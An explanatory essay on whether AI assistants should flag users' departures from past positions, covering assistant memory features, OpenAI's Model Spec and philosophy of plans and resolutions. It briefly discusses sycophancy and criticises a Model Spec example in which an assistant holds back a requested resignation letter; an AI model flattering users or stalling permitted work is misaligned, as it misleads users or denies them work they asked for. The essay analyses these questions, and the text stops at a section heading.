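# Should an AI assistant tell users when they contradict their own past positions?

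## What counts as contradicting yourself, and what an assistant remembers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for their users. In early versions, each conversation began more or less from scratch. Now their developers keep information from earlier conversations and feed it into later ones. An assistant can therefore compare what someone asks for today with what the same person decided or argued months ago and mention the difference, as friends and colleagues often do, with mixed results.

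A *past position* is a decision, belief, preference, value or commitment that the user expressed earlier. The *record* is whatever the assistant has stored or can retrieve about that position, which may differ from what the user said or meant. A *departure* is a present statement or request that does not fit a past position, whatever the reason. A *flag* is a remark by the assistant telling the user about a departure.

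This section uses three users as examples. In example A, someone building a web shop chooses PostgreSQL, a database that keeps data in linked tables, over MongoDB, which keeps it in free-form documents. The recorded reasons are that customers, orders and payments refer to one another, and that the user wants the database itself to reject an order that has no customer. Some weeks later, the user asks for a function that saves new orders to a MongoDB collection.

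In example B, a user resolves in March not to take work calls on Sundays, then asks in June for help scheduling one.

In example C, a user once argued against rent control (legal limits on rent), saying that it discourages building. The user now asks for an essay in favour of rent control.

Each of these requests is a departure because it fits badly enough with what the user expressed before that an attentive colleague might ask about it. None meets the stricter standard of logical contradiction, which requires two statements that cannot both be true. "I chose PostgreSQL in April" and "I want MongoDB code in June" can both be true. The rent-control request is even further from a contradiction, because asking for an essay asserts nothing. Students and lawyers routinely ask for arguments they reject.

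### Kinds of position

How badly two positions fit together depends partly on what kind they are. A decision stays in force until someone reopens it, because other work builds on it. By June the web shop presumably has tables, queries and backups that depend on PostgreSQL. Beliefs should follow the evidence, so a reasonable person may drop one after reading something new. Preferences need no reasons, so someone who likes quiet dinners can want a loud bar this Friday without having slipped up. Values, such as family time or fairness to tenants, are general, and most people hold several that conflict, so a single act rarely shows that someone has given one up.

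People make commitments to bind a later self who will want to do otherwise. The user made the March resolution for moments like the one in June. So wanting to break it now is weak evidence that the commitment has ended, whereas a user's present wish is nearly all the evidence there is about a preference.

In practice, the kinds are hard to tell apart from the words alone. "No work calls on Sundays" could express a taste, a value or a vow. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a personal preference or constraint, and that statement is ambiguous in the same way. A vegetarian who asks for a chicken recipe may be departing from a religious commitment or a passing taste, or may be cooking for guests.

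Memory records contain positions of these kinds as well as names and addresses. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found psychological information in 52% of them. It sorted this information using categories from research on how people understand other minds. "Desires" included preferences, aspirations and goals, "intentions" were commitments to a plan, and "beliefs" included both a person's picture of reality and their values. These categories are sensible for a privacy study but too coarse for judging departures from past positions, since a view about housing supply and a conviction about fairness both count as "beliefs". The wording of an entry matters too. If a user resolves not to work on Sundays and the system writes "prefers not to work on Sundays", it has recorded a resolution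 as a taste before anyone asks whether the user broke it.

### Three readings of a departure

A departure from a past position can have three explanations. It is a *revision* if the user has changed their mind. It is a *lapse* if the user still holds the position but departs from it through forgetting, haste or weakness of will. It is an *apparent contradiction* if the conflict disappears after accounting for context, scope or an error in the record.

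| Example | Revision | Lapse | Apparent contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: MongoDB code | The data changed shape and the user moved the project to MongoDB | The user copied from a tutorial and forgot which database the project runs on | The function is for another project |
| B: Sunday call | The user has a new job with Mondays off and has dropped the rule | The user still wants Sundays free but finds this client hard to refuse | The rule had an exception for emergencies, which the record omits |
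| C: Rent-control essay | New studies persuaded the user | The user has forgotten evidence that would still persuade them | A debating club assigned the user that side |

The user might type the same message in every case along a row. A phrase such as "we've switched" would show which case applies, but people often leave it out because they are writing to get a function or a calendar entry and see no need to explain what they said in April. The lapse in the rent-control row is a strained example, because although people forget decisions and break resolutions, they seldom ask by mistake for eight hundred words defending a policy they oppose.

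Researchers who build memory systems have run into the same ambiguity. *PreCoMem* (2026), a design for long-term dialogue agents, gives the example of a user who has long been enthusiastic about parties ("I wouldn't miss weekend gatherings"), then skips one invitation and does something alone. The system scores how surprising this is, given what it has stored and how reliable that evidence is. A busy week at work could explain a single skip, so the system keeps its description of the user as a "social enthusiast." It gives more weight to the possibility that the description no longer fits when the user shows the same pattern in later sessions and mentions declining most invitations. The system corrects the description after several further sessions, in which the user mentions no longer feeling bored without gatherings.

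Waiting like this works for a memory that updates itself quietly. It is less useful to an assistant that has to answer a request now. In example B, the assistant can't wait to see whether the user schedules five more Sunday calls. The *PreCoMem* procedure also looks for evidence that the person has changed, but repetition is ambiguous evidence. Someone who works every Sunday in June may have abandoned the resolution, or may be failing to keep it every week.

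Test sets for memory draw related distinctions. *MemConflict* (2026) sorts conflicts into changes over time, plain contradictions, and cases where each item holds under its own conditions. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) has 75 questions on whether a system returns the current preference after an explicit change, 45 on contradictions between sessions, and 40 on whether it suppresses a statement the user has retracted. Revisions and many apparent contradictions fit these categories easily, but lapses don't fit naturally. The tests measure whether a system can identify which stored item is valid now, and in a lapse the old position is still valid even though the new request goes against it. A system that always favored the newest evidence might treat the June call as a change of position and overwrite the resolution.

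Under these readings, an assistant can make two kinds of mistake. It raises a *false flag* when the user has not really departed from a past position, or has knowingly revised it. It makes a *missed flag* error when it doesn't mention a departure that the user had not noticed and would have wanted to know about.

### One conversation or several months

Suppose the user in example A settles on PostgreSQL and, half an hour later in the same chat, asks for MongoDB code. The assistant can notice the change without a memory feature. A language model produces each reply from the text in its *context window*, the text it can process at once, which in a chat of ordinary length includes the earlier messages word for word. According to Google's help page on Gemini's personalization, for example, switching personalization off in the middle of a chat stops Gemini from drawing on past chats, but Gemini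 can still use the earlier parts of the current one.

A slip or a misunderstanding is also more likely when the statements are only half an hour apart, because the user has had little time to migrate a database or rethink housing policy, although people do change their minds while they talk. Both the user and the assistant can check the earlier messages. Pointing out the contradiction here resembles an ordinary request for clarification.

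Across months, almost all of this reverses. The user has had time to change their mind and may not remember the earlier conversation. The assistant may have only a one-line note that leaves out the doubts and conditions in the original exchange. Some cases fall in between, such as a software project that runs over twenty chats in six weeks, with its files kept together throughout. Most of the difficulties arise after long gaps, because the assistant then depends on its record.

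### How an assistant comes to have a record

A language model does not by itself retain anything from one conversation to the next. Instead, the product built around it stores text and uses several methods to place some of it in the context window alongside the user's new message.

*Saved memories* are short entries in a list, such as "is training for a marathon". The user can ask for one ("remember that…"), but in the data that Dash and colleagues examined, only 84 of the 2,050 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request. ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The researchers detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few that were phrased differently, but too few to change the result much. They judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had provided. The sample was small (80 people, of whom 65 had any entries)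 and predates ChatGPT's current memory design. Still, most users in it had a list of positions that they had not asked ChatGPT to save.

Entries in such a list can also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its older system. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes how a user's former and present religious views can both stay in memory and get mixed together. Grush also once ran a mock investment exercise and made clear that it was for fun, but almost six months later the assistant brought up one of the pretend stocks as a real holding.

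With *retrieval from past chats*, the product keeps old conversations, and software searches them for passages related to the current request and adds those to the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It can recover the user's own words, including any reasons they gave, if the search runs and finds the right passage.

A *machine-written summary* condenses many conversations into a profile. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT does this with a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which since the June 2026 update has produced continuous prose under headings such as work and travel, whereas the older system kept a list of separate facts. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the contents of a similar log as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". OpenAI also wants memories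 to stay current, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This updating improves restaurant tips but makes it harder to notice when users depart from past positions, because an assistant can compare a present request with a past position only if some trace of that position survives the rewriting.

The remaining routes depend on the user's effort. *Standing instructions* are text that the user writes once and the assistant receives in every chat. *Project files* are documents that the user attaches to a folder of related conversations. For example A, a design document with the heading "Why PostgreSQL" would be about as good a record as there could be. Some assistants can also consult connected email, calendars and storage, where the user's positions may appear in messages to other people.

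### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer in late 2026

ChatGPT can draw on all of these, depending on plan and region. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (the company's name for standing instructions), library files and connected apps such as Gmail. It also says that memory does not retain every detail, and that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context seems likely to help. ChatGPT will therefore miss some departures from a user's past positions because it did not search for them. The free plan allows 1,500 characters of standing instructions and five files per project, while paid plans allow 5,000 characters and 25 or 40 files, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a September review of the makers' help pages.

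*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, explains that Claude saves memory as separate topics while a conversation is still going on. Memory is on by default for personal plans, including the free one. Searching past chats is a separate feature for paying users, and its results link to the original conversations. Each project has its own memory. Claude Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks, uses the same memory when those tasks run in the cloud. A user's departure from a past position may therefore come up during delegated work, when nobody is watching the chat.

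Google's assistant, Gemini, uses past chats to derive what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights". Users can add standing instructions, which stay until the user deletes them, but Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. In November Google began to roll out a memory summary that sorts what Gemini has gathered into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account abroad. Since March, as Gaertner recounts, Google has also let people import memories from other assistants, so Gemini may use a record that a competitor's model wrote.

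These differences determine what an assistant could notice in the three examples. For the database, the old chat or a project file is far more useful than a summary line such as "uses PostgreSQL", because it can include the reasons for the choice, which show whether it still makes sense. For the Sunday resolution, a short entry might be enough if it kept the date and any exceptions. The rent-control argument may be missing altogether. By default, Claude does not store politics or religious beliefs in memory, and a case against rent control could well count as politics, although a paying user could still ask Claude to search for the old conversation. Google states that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers when Memory is on, and OpenAI warns that such information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. Whether the old argument is available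 when the user asks for a new essay could therefore depend on which assistant they use.

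## Reasons to tell the user: honesty and usefulness

In example A, the user asks for a function that saves orders to MongoDB. Suppose the assistant's context window contains the April conversation in which the same user chose PostgreSQL. The user may have forgotten that conversation, and not mentioning it can look dishonest.

Whether it is dishonest depends on the kind of silence. Lying means stating a falsehood so that someone will believe it. An assistant would lie if the user asked whether the project already had a database and it answered no. Withholding means keeping back information and so leaving someone with a false picture. Volunteering means offering information that nobody asked for. Hardly anyone defends lying, and hardly anyone wants an assistant to volunteer everything in its memory, so the disagreement is about whether silence over a departure amounts to withholding. (Philosophers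 disagree about whether a program can intend to deceive, but the distinction still applies to what developers train it to write.)

### Can silence mislead people about their own decisions?

The obvious objection is that the user supplied the information. A doctor who withholds a test result hides something the patient had no way of knowing. But the user in example A made the PostgreSQL decision and explained it, so it seems odd to accuse an assistant of concealing it from them.

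People forget what they have said. Someone might tell a colleague about a trip to Oslo next Thursday, then a few days later ask the colleague to book a dentist's appointment near home for that same Thursday. If the colleague remembers the trip but books the appointment without mentioning it, the colleague hasn't lied, but has let the person go on thinking that Thursday is free. It makes no difference how the colleague learned about the trip, because what matters is what the person believes when they ask.

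In example A, whether honesty gives the assistant a reason to speak depends on why the user made the request. If it is a lapse, the user falsely believes the function will fit the shop, and the assistant could correct that in one sentence. If the user has changed their mind or wants the function for another project, there is no false belief to correct. The assistant usually can't tell which of these is the case, so honesty gives it a stronger reason to speak when the user is more likely to be relying on a mistake, but doesn't require it to report every mismatch.

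The honesty argument is weaker in the other two examples. Someone who resolved in March to keep Sundays free probably remembers in June that a Sunday call breaks the rule, so the assistant hides nothing by staying silent. In example C, the user may have forgotten the old point about discouraging building, but a request for a one-sided essay doesn't depend on any belief that the point would correct.

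Even when silence about a contradiction would be honest, an assistant can also say something false by adding a friendly remark. If it hands over the MongoDB function and writes that the code will work in the shop without changes, that statement is untrue, and it is objectionable whether or not assistants have a duty to volunteer information.

If an assistant often mentions conflicts with earlier decisions, users will start to assume there is no conflict when it says nothing. That assumption is risky when the assistant searches only part of a user's history, so a developer who has the assistant point out conflicts is partly responsible for explaining what it has not checked.

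### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes the rule "Do not lie". This rule forbids both false statements and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An assistant that never retrieved the April chat doesn't break the rule, because it didn't withhold anything deliberately. A lapse in example A meets the "materially" condition, but the rent-control essay hardly does.

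The same rule requires the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", including side effects of its advice that the request did not clearly imply. This may justify speaking up in example A better than the rule on omission does. The new function would put orders in one database while payments stay in another, and the assistant can say so without commenting on the user's consistency.

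OpenAI also has a rule against sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, which training on users' approval can encourage. Under this rule, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. If it told the user in April that PostgreSQL suited the shop because the data were so interlinked, it has no reason to call MongoDB an excellent choice for the same data in June, though the user may have good reasons for changing their mind. But the rule is about the assistant's own judgement, so the assistant can follow it by keeping its assessment steady and explaining what MongoDB does badly, without mentioning that the user once shared that assessment.

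The rule applies more strongly when the user asks for an opinion. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks what the assistant thinks of their haiku, which doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI marks one reply as a violation because it only praises the poem and doesn't point out the missing pattern. By analogy, if a user asks for comments on a plan to keep orders in MongoDB, the assistant should tell them that the plan drops a requirement they once thought important.

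The OpenAI guideline closest to flagging contradictions is "Highlight possible misalignments". OpenAI writes that in most situations the assistant should just help with the task. If the conversation seems to be heading against the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should note this briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. The aim is to get user and assistant "back on the same page", never to persuade, and the assistant must not become annoying or argumentative. OpenAI favors speaking up partly because an assistant that proceeds without mentioning a discrepancy can seem to have a hidden agenda, which undermines trust.

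One of the guideline's examples depends on memory. A user who is sick of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant recalls that the user's priorities were saving for a home and keeping a stable income, writes "I want to pause before drafting a resignation letter", and suggests other options. OpenAI marks a reply that just provides a good letter as a violation.

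The approved reply goes further than the guideline because it holds back the letter, when a two-sentence note above the letter would be enough. The user might have savings or another offer, and they aren't committed to anything until they send the letter. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells the assistant to attempt the task while asking its questions, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear, so the user should get the letter and the reminder together. The example supports reminding users of a past position, but it is a poor model for making them wait.

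### What it means that users can override a guideline

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with root and system rules first, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and guidelines. The rules on lying and sycophancy are at user level. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user can change defaults at that level, such as truthfulness, only by an explicit instruction, so that any shift stays visible. Users can override guidelines implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

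A user can opt out of flags under "Highlight possible misalignments" without saying so, because contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history all count as evidence of what the user wants. If someone has answered the last three reminders with "just the code, please", the assistant has grounds to stop. The user's history can therefore be a reason to flag a contradiction or a reason not to. The risk is that one irritable reply could stop reminders that the user would normally want.

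Developers can also override the guideline. In a related example from the 2025 document, a developer asks the assistant to add type labels to code that contains a bug and return only the modified code. OpenAI wants the assistant to neither fix nor mention the bug, because another program may consume the output. In an interactive chat, the assistant can alert the user. It would treat a MongoDB request that arrives through an automated pipeline the same way as the type label request.

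None of this justifies following the April decision instead of the June request. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the assistant should follow the later one. It should therefore write the MongoDB code, and the only open question is whether it should also mention the contradiction.

### The October 2026 rewrite

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Pointing out a contradiction can help users understand, but pressuring them about it makes it harder for them to choose for themselves.

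Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that closely fits example B. In it, OpenAI says a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email or see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. The model "can surface these considerations" when appropriate, but must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. So the assistant may mention the Sunday rule, but may not refuse to schedule the call because it expects the user to be grateful later. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now also asks the model to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override.

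The rewrite includes a section on memory, "Consider context carefully". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is stale, misread or unsuitable for the audience. The model should also separate what the user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. By that last principle, it should not assume that a user who once snapped at a reminder never wants another.

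Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The two that Cornelißen describes fit this complaint. In one, an agent that pays invoices automatically must ask before paying if the bank details have changed. In the other, the model must not reveal a user's pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues. Almost everyone would agree with both answers, but people would disagree far more about whether to mention a broken resolution.

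### What a flag saves

In example A, pointing out a lapse can save the user from having to repair their data. If the assistant says nothing, at best the function fails at once because the project has no MongoDB server, and the user loses a few minutes. But the user might set up a server to make the error go away. New orders then go into MongoDB while customers and payments stay in PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL rejects the next payment because it refers to an order that isn't in its tables, and the user removes the check to get the shop working. The system then accepts orders without a customer, which the user had chosen PostgreSQL to prevent. Backups of the old database miss the new orders, and someone eventually has to move them back and match them up by hand.

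The assistant could prevent all this by including one sentence with the function: "The shop's other tables are in PostgreSQL, so tell me if you'd like this for PostgreSQL instead." Suppose the sentence takes fifteen seconds to read and answer, and an unnoticed mix-up wastes four hours. Flagging would then save as much time as it takes if it caught one real lapse in 960 attempts. These figures are invented, and they make flagging look better than it is because they count only time. Users will stop reading a remark that is irrelevant 959 times out of 960 and will miss it when it matters, so the small amount of time a single flag takes is a weak argument for a general habit of flagging.

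Any competent assistant could explain that MongoDB leaves it to the application to check that an order's customer exists, but it would need the record of the April conversation to know that this user cares about that check and has already built around it.

In example B, a flag instead gives the user the chance to offer Monday. It is worth most before the assistant sends anything, because moving the call becomes awkward once the client has accepted. But if the user remembers the resolution and finds the client hard to refuse, the reminder adds no new information and can help only by making the resolution harder to ignore when they are tempted to break it. Some people want that, and a user who said "hold me to this" in March has asked for it. If the user only mentioned the resolution, the case for a flag depends on a guess that they would welcome it.

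For the rent-control essay, the assistant would probably help more by using the record to write the essay than by remarking on it. The user once argued that rent control discourages building, and a good essay in favour should answer that objection. The assistant can answer it without mentioning that the user once made it.

### Software designed to speak up

*Design Sketches*, a rough January 2026 research note from the group Forethought, outlines five possible technologies to help people make decisions they would endorse, two of which concern past positions.

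"Reflection scaffolding" is an AI coach that uses the user's journals, voice notes and calendar to build a psychological map of them, which it encrypts and stores locally. The user and coach agree on what kind of support the user wants. The coach lets the user do most of the talking, asks questions, repeats back things it has heard, and pushes back where something seems wrong. It helps the user separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want". That distinction is useful for the Sunday resolution, because the user may have copied the rule from an article about burnout and never cared much about Sundays.

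"Guardian angels" run on top of email, chat, documents and the phone, and step in unprompted when the user seems about to do something "risky, wasteful, unkind, or misaligned with your stated values". The software would read recent messages, calendar pressure and prior commitments, looking for common pitfalls and signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry, in which the user may decide badly. It could then offer one-click alternatives, such as rewriting a message, deferring it or getting a second opinion.

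Forethought grades the response by severity and context. At the lowest level, the software does nothing. Above that, it shows a subtle visual cue that the user can expand, then asks gentle questions, then gives an explicit warning with detailed analysis. It could also optionally alert a trusted outside party. This improves on a choice between speaking and staying silent. A small "conflicts with April decision" marker beside the MongoDB function would help a user who had forgotten the decision and barely distract one who had moved the project. The Sunday call might justify a question, and the essay might need no response. Alerting someone else about a broken resolution would be hard to defend unless the user had set that up.

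Forethought acknowledges that guardian angels probably need high reliability before people will tolerate them, because "otherwise they'd just be annoying". People might also find them overly paternalistic, and Forethought suggests that "catching silly mistakes" might be a better frame than enhancing human judgement. Changing only the label would not answer these objections, but limiting the software to catching such mistakes would help a lot. It would still warn users about the wrong database, but would drop most remarks about how they spend their Sundays or what they think of rent control.

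These proposals are sketches that haven't been tested in trials. They also describe products that people would choose for this purpose, with support they had agreed to. Someone who opens ChatGPT to get a function written hasn't chosen that, so the case for a guardian angel applies only partly to a general assistant.

### When the assistant follows a rule the user forgot

An assistant can also keep following an old instruction that no longer suits the user. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Later, much of the most useful material on AI and education began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. The instruction stayed in the tool's memory file, and for months the tool filtered that material out.

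Nothing looked wrong because, as Illingworth puts it, "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". Colleagues kept emailing him papers that the tool should have found. For a while he thought this showed how well connected he was, but eventually he read the file.

A system that watches for departures would probably have missed this. Each new search was compatible with the rule, and Illingworth had not said he had changed his mind. But his circumstances had changed, and the old instruction no longer served its original purpose. OpenAI's priorities would not have solved the problem either. According to Cornelißen, a preference that the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. "Peer-reviewed only" was an explicit instruction, and no later one contradicted it.

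A line below each set of results would have helped: "Peer-reviewed work only, following your instruction from last year; 23 preprints left out." The user would then have known which past instruction shaped the results and what it excluded, without being accused of inconsistency.

### Flag the departure, or disclose the record?

Honesty is a stronger reason to disclose the record than to flag a contradiction. If a stored instruction changes what the assistant gives the user, the user may not know this, and only the assistant can explain it. An assistant that answered the MongoDB request with PostgreSQL code because of something in its memory, without saying so, would owe the user an explanation even if the substitution turned out to be right. Flagging concerns the user's own conduct, so the honesty argument for it depends on a guess that the user has forgotten something.

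The new Spec also leans towards disclosure. Cornelißen reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and that the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. But Mowshowitz summarizes the new guidance as telling the model to use context silently or naturally when possible. That is sensible for small things like a restaurant tip, where users don't want a list of the memories behind it. Silence is harder to justify for a rule that removes half of someone's search results, and the user can't ask about the rule without first suspecting that it exists. Illingworth adds that even asking the tool to state his rules would not have revealed the line he had forgotten.

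However, disclosing the records that shaped an answer won't alert the user to every contradiction. If the assistant retrieves the PostgreSQL decision but ignores it when writing the MongoDB function, the record hasn't shaped the answer, so there is nothing to disclose, and the user's shop is still about to split its orders between two databases. In that case the assistant can state the assumption behind the code: "I've written this for a separate MongoDB project, since the shop runs on PostgreSQL." If the assumption is wrong, the user can correct it in a few words.

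## Reasons to hold back: autonomy, paternalism and the freedom to change one's mind

Almost no one will be offended if an assistant asks which database their code is for. A reminder about a resolution or an old political opinion is more personal, because it implies that what the user said months ago should have some influence on what they do today. The user might answer that they are free to want something else now. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what authority a person's earlier self has over their present one, which philosophers disagree about.

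### Does an earlier self have any authority?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Many desires can fade harmlessly because people want them fulfilled only for as long as they have them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they still feel like swimming then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for it, and wanting to be one of the city's saviours even if he later loses the wish. Then a new passion takes over and the wish fades, which raises the question of whether he still has a reason to pay.

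Parfit thinks people can rationally ignore an old desire if they have changed their mind about what is worth wanting, because the desire rested on a judgement they now reject. He makes an exception for changes that people regard as corruption, and mentions poets who make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions. Other desires fade without any change of judgement. Someone may want above all to be a poet from the age of seven to 24, then lose the desire while thinking poetry as worthwhile as ever. Parfit says most of us would find it hard to believe that this person has a strong reason to write poems now. He is arguing against a theory of self-interest that gives equal weight to all of a person's desires, whenever they occur, so he does not give a complete account of past desires. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts his case for disregarding them. Still,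 the argument is a difficulty for anyone who wants an assistant to speak up for a wish the user has dropped.

It is even more awkward in example C. If the user has read new studies and now favours rent control, having once held the old opinion gives them no reason to hold it now. The old argument may still be good, but that depends on whether rent control discourages building.

Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that what someone ought to believe now does not depend directly on what they believed earlier, and that their own past beliefs should count for them just as another person's beliefs would. He describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a conference hall full of physicists who hold different interpretations seems fine. Hedden attributes the difference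 to evidence rather than to any consistency that people owe their past selves but not strangers. The physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence, while Frank's changes of view are unreasonable because his evidence stays the same all day.

Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. The evidence each copy has is enough to say what she should believe, without settling which copy, if either, is the original traveller.

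On Hedden's view, "You argued that rent control discourages building" should move the user no more than the same argument from a stranger would. But Hedden allows people to defer to anyone they take to be an expert, and a user who spent a winter reading housing studies and has forgotten them might regard their earlier self as one. The earlier position would then be worth mentioning, as a well-read friend's opinion might be.

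That paper is only about belief. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's later book, describes how he also denies that rationality requires a person's actions to be unified over time. The review explains that this is hard to accept because finishing a degree means choosing a subject and then sticking to it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one requirement that runs across time, that people fill in the details of plans they have already made. If Hedden is right about action, the Sunday resolution has no force of its own in June, and only the user's present reasons for resting count. But plans seem to be a harder case for him than beliefs.

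### Why plans and resolutions deserve some stability

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons why people plan ahead. They often lack time to deliberate when they have to act, and they need to coordinate their activities with each other and with those of other people. A plan serves neither purpose if the person who made it keeps reconsidering it. The default is therefore not to reconsider a plan, although plans can be revoked.

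Bratman gives the example of someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and then finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. They might switch if they reconsidered, but reconsidering takes effort and can upset other arrangements. If the effort and disruption outweigh the gain from switching, it can be reasonable to go in anyway. People mostly don't calculate this. They rely on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve the person in the long run.

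This gives the user some reason to keep the Sunday resolution, particularly if their family has arranged its weekends around it. It also gives them some reason to keep to the decision they made in June. If they have already thought about the call and decided to hold it, a flag would prompt them to reopen a settled question, and Bratman's argument explains why that is a drawback. His account hardly applies to rent control, because an opinion about housing isn't a plan.

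Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention whose function is partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person fears they will have. Someone who changes their mind about a restaurant is at worst fickle, but abandoning a resolution can be weakness of will, which Holton defines as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the inclinations it was supposed to defeat. Some revisions are reasonable. For example, someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, should drink if they are desperately thirsty after one. It is also not weak-willed to give up a resolution after becoming convinced that its premise was false, unless that conviction is a rationalization produced by the temptation.

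One reason to trust the person who made the resolution over the one who wants to break it comes from how people value things that are close in time. Parfit describes a bias towards the near, in which concern for a reward rises steeply just before it arrives. As a simple model, suppose the pull of a reward equals its size divided by one plus the number of days until it comes. Saying yes to the client brings immediate relief, worth 6, while saying no brings a free Sunday, worth 10, four days later. Ninety days earlier, in March, the pulls are 6/91 (about 0.07) for relief and 10/95 (about 0.11) for the free Sunday, so the free Sunday has the stronger pull. When the client asks, they are 6 and 2, so relief does. The numbers are invented, but the reversal is familiar. It wouldn't happen to someone who discounted the future by a constant percentage each day.

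On this explanation, the March self judged better because it was further from the temptation, not because it came earlier. Looking back in July, the user may judge just as well and may decide that the rule was silly.

Hinchman (2017) finds both Bratman's and Holton's accounts unsatisfactory. He asks why, if a person would abandon a plan on reconsidering it, the view of the self who has to act shouldn't settle what is rational. His own answer is that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" by a story they tell about their lives. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that the ordinary idea of weakness of will is a cluster of features, and that neither acting against one's judgement nor abandoning resolutions captures it alone. A developer who wanted an assistant to detect weakness of will would therefore lack an agreed definition.

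Of the positions in the three examples, the resolution most deserves to be weighed against what the user wants now. But whether breaking it would be unreasonable depends on facts the assistant often doesn't know, such as whether the user has a new job with Mondays off.

### The Anchoring Problem

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) treats this question as a design problem. He imagines a personalized adviser, software that helps people live better by their own values. It uses what the user tells it, and perhaps other data, to model both the user as they are and their *aspirational self*, the person they would like to become. The adviser then recommends whatever it predicts will narrow the gap between them.

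Suppose a user staying with a generous host is offered a meat dish and asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser models the user's aspirational self as a vegetarian, so it advises against it. The user replies that this is not who they are or who they want to be. The adviser could *drop anchor*, keeping the values the user started with, or *chase the horizon*, adopting whatever values they now profess. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem. Always dropping anchor would hold users to values they have outgrown, but always chasing the horizon would mean accepting every excuse.

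He considers three explanations for the user's reply. The models may be wrong, or too coarse for the situation. They may have been right until the user's values changed. Or they may still be right, and the user denies it because of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge. The first is close to an apparent contradiction, the second to a revision and the third to a lapse, except that in the third the user also disowns the value they are departing from.

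Lang thinks it is easy to tell an error in the model from a change of mind if the user is honest and self-aware. "I have never thought that" suggests an error, while "I no longer think that" suggests a change. In the third case, the user says one of these things but is insincere or mistaken. Lang adds that errors become less likely as the adviser gets more and better data. A general assistant therefore has reason to suspect its record first, since its only evidence that someone is vegetarian might be a note from one conversation about dinner.

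In the hard cases, a change of values sounds exactly like an excuse. Lang takes an example from the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu. A user who accepts utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever brings about the most good overall, receives advice that seems to demand too much and decides that the theory must be wrong. They may have discovered that they never fully accepted it, or they may have moved from "I find this too hard" to "this is too much to ask" because the second is more comfortable. Lang points out that living up to one's values often does feel too demanding when one has to act on them, so the feeling alone can't show which has happened.

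### Callard on weakness of will and aspiration

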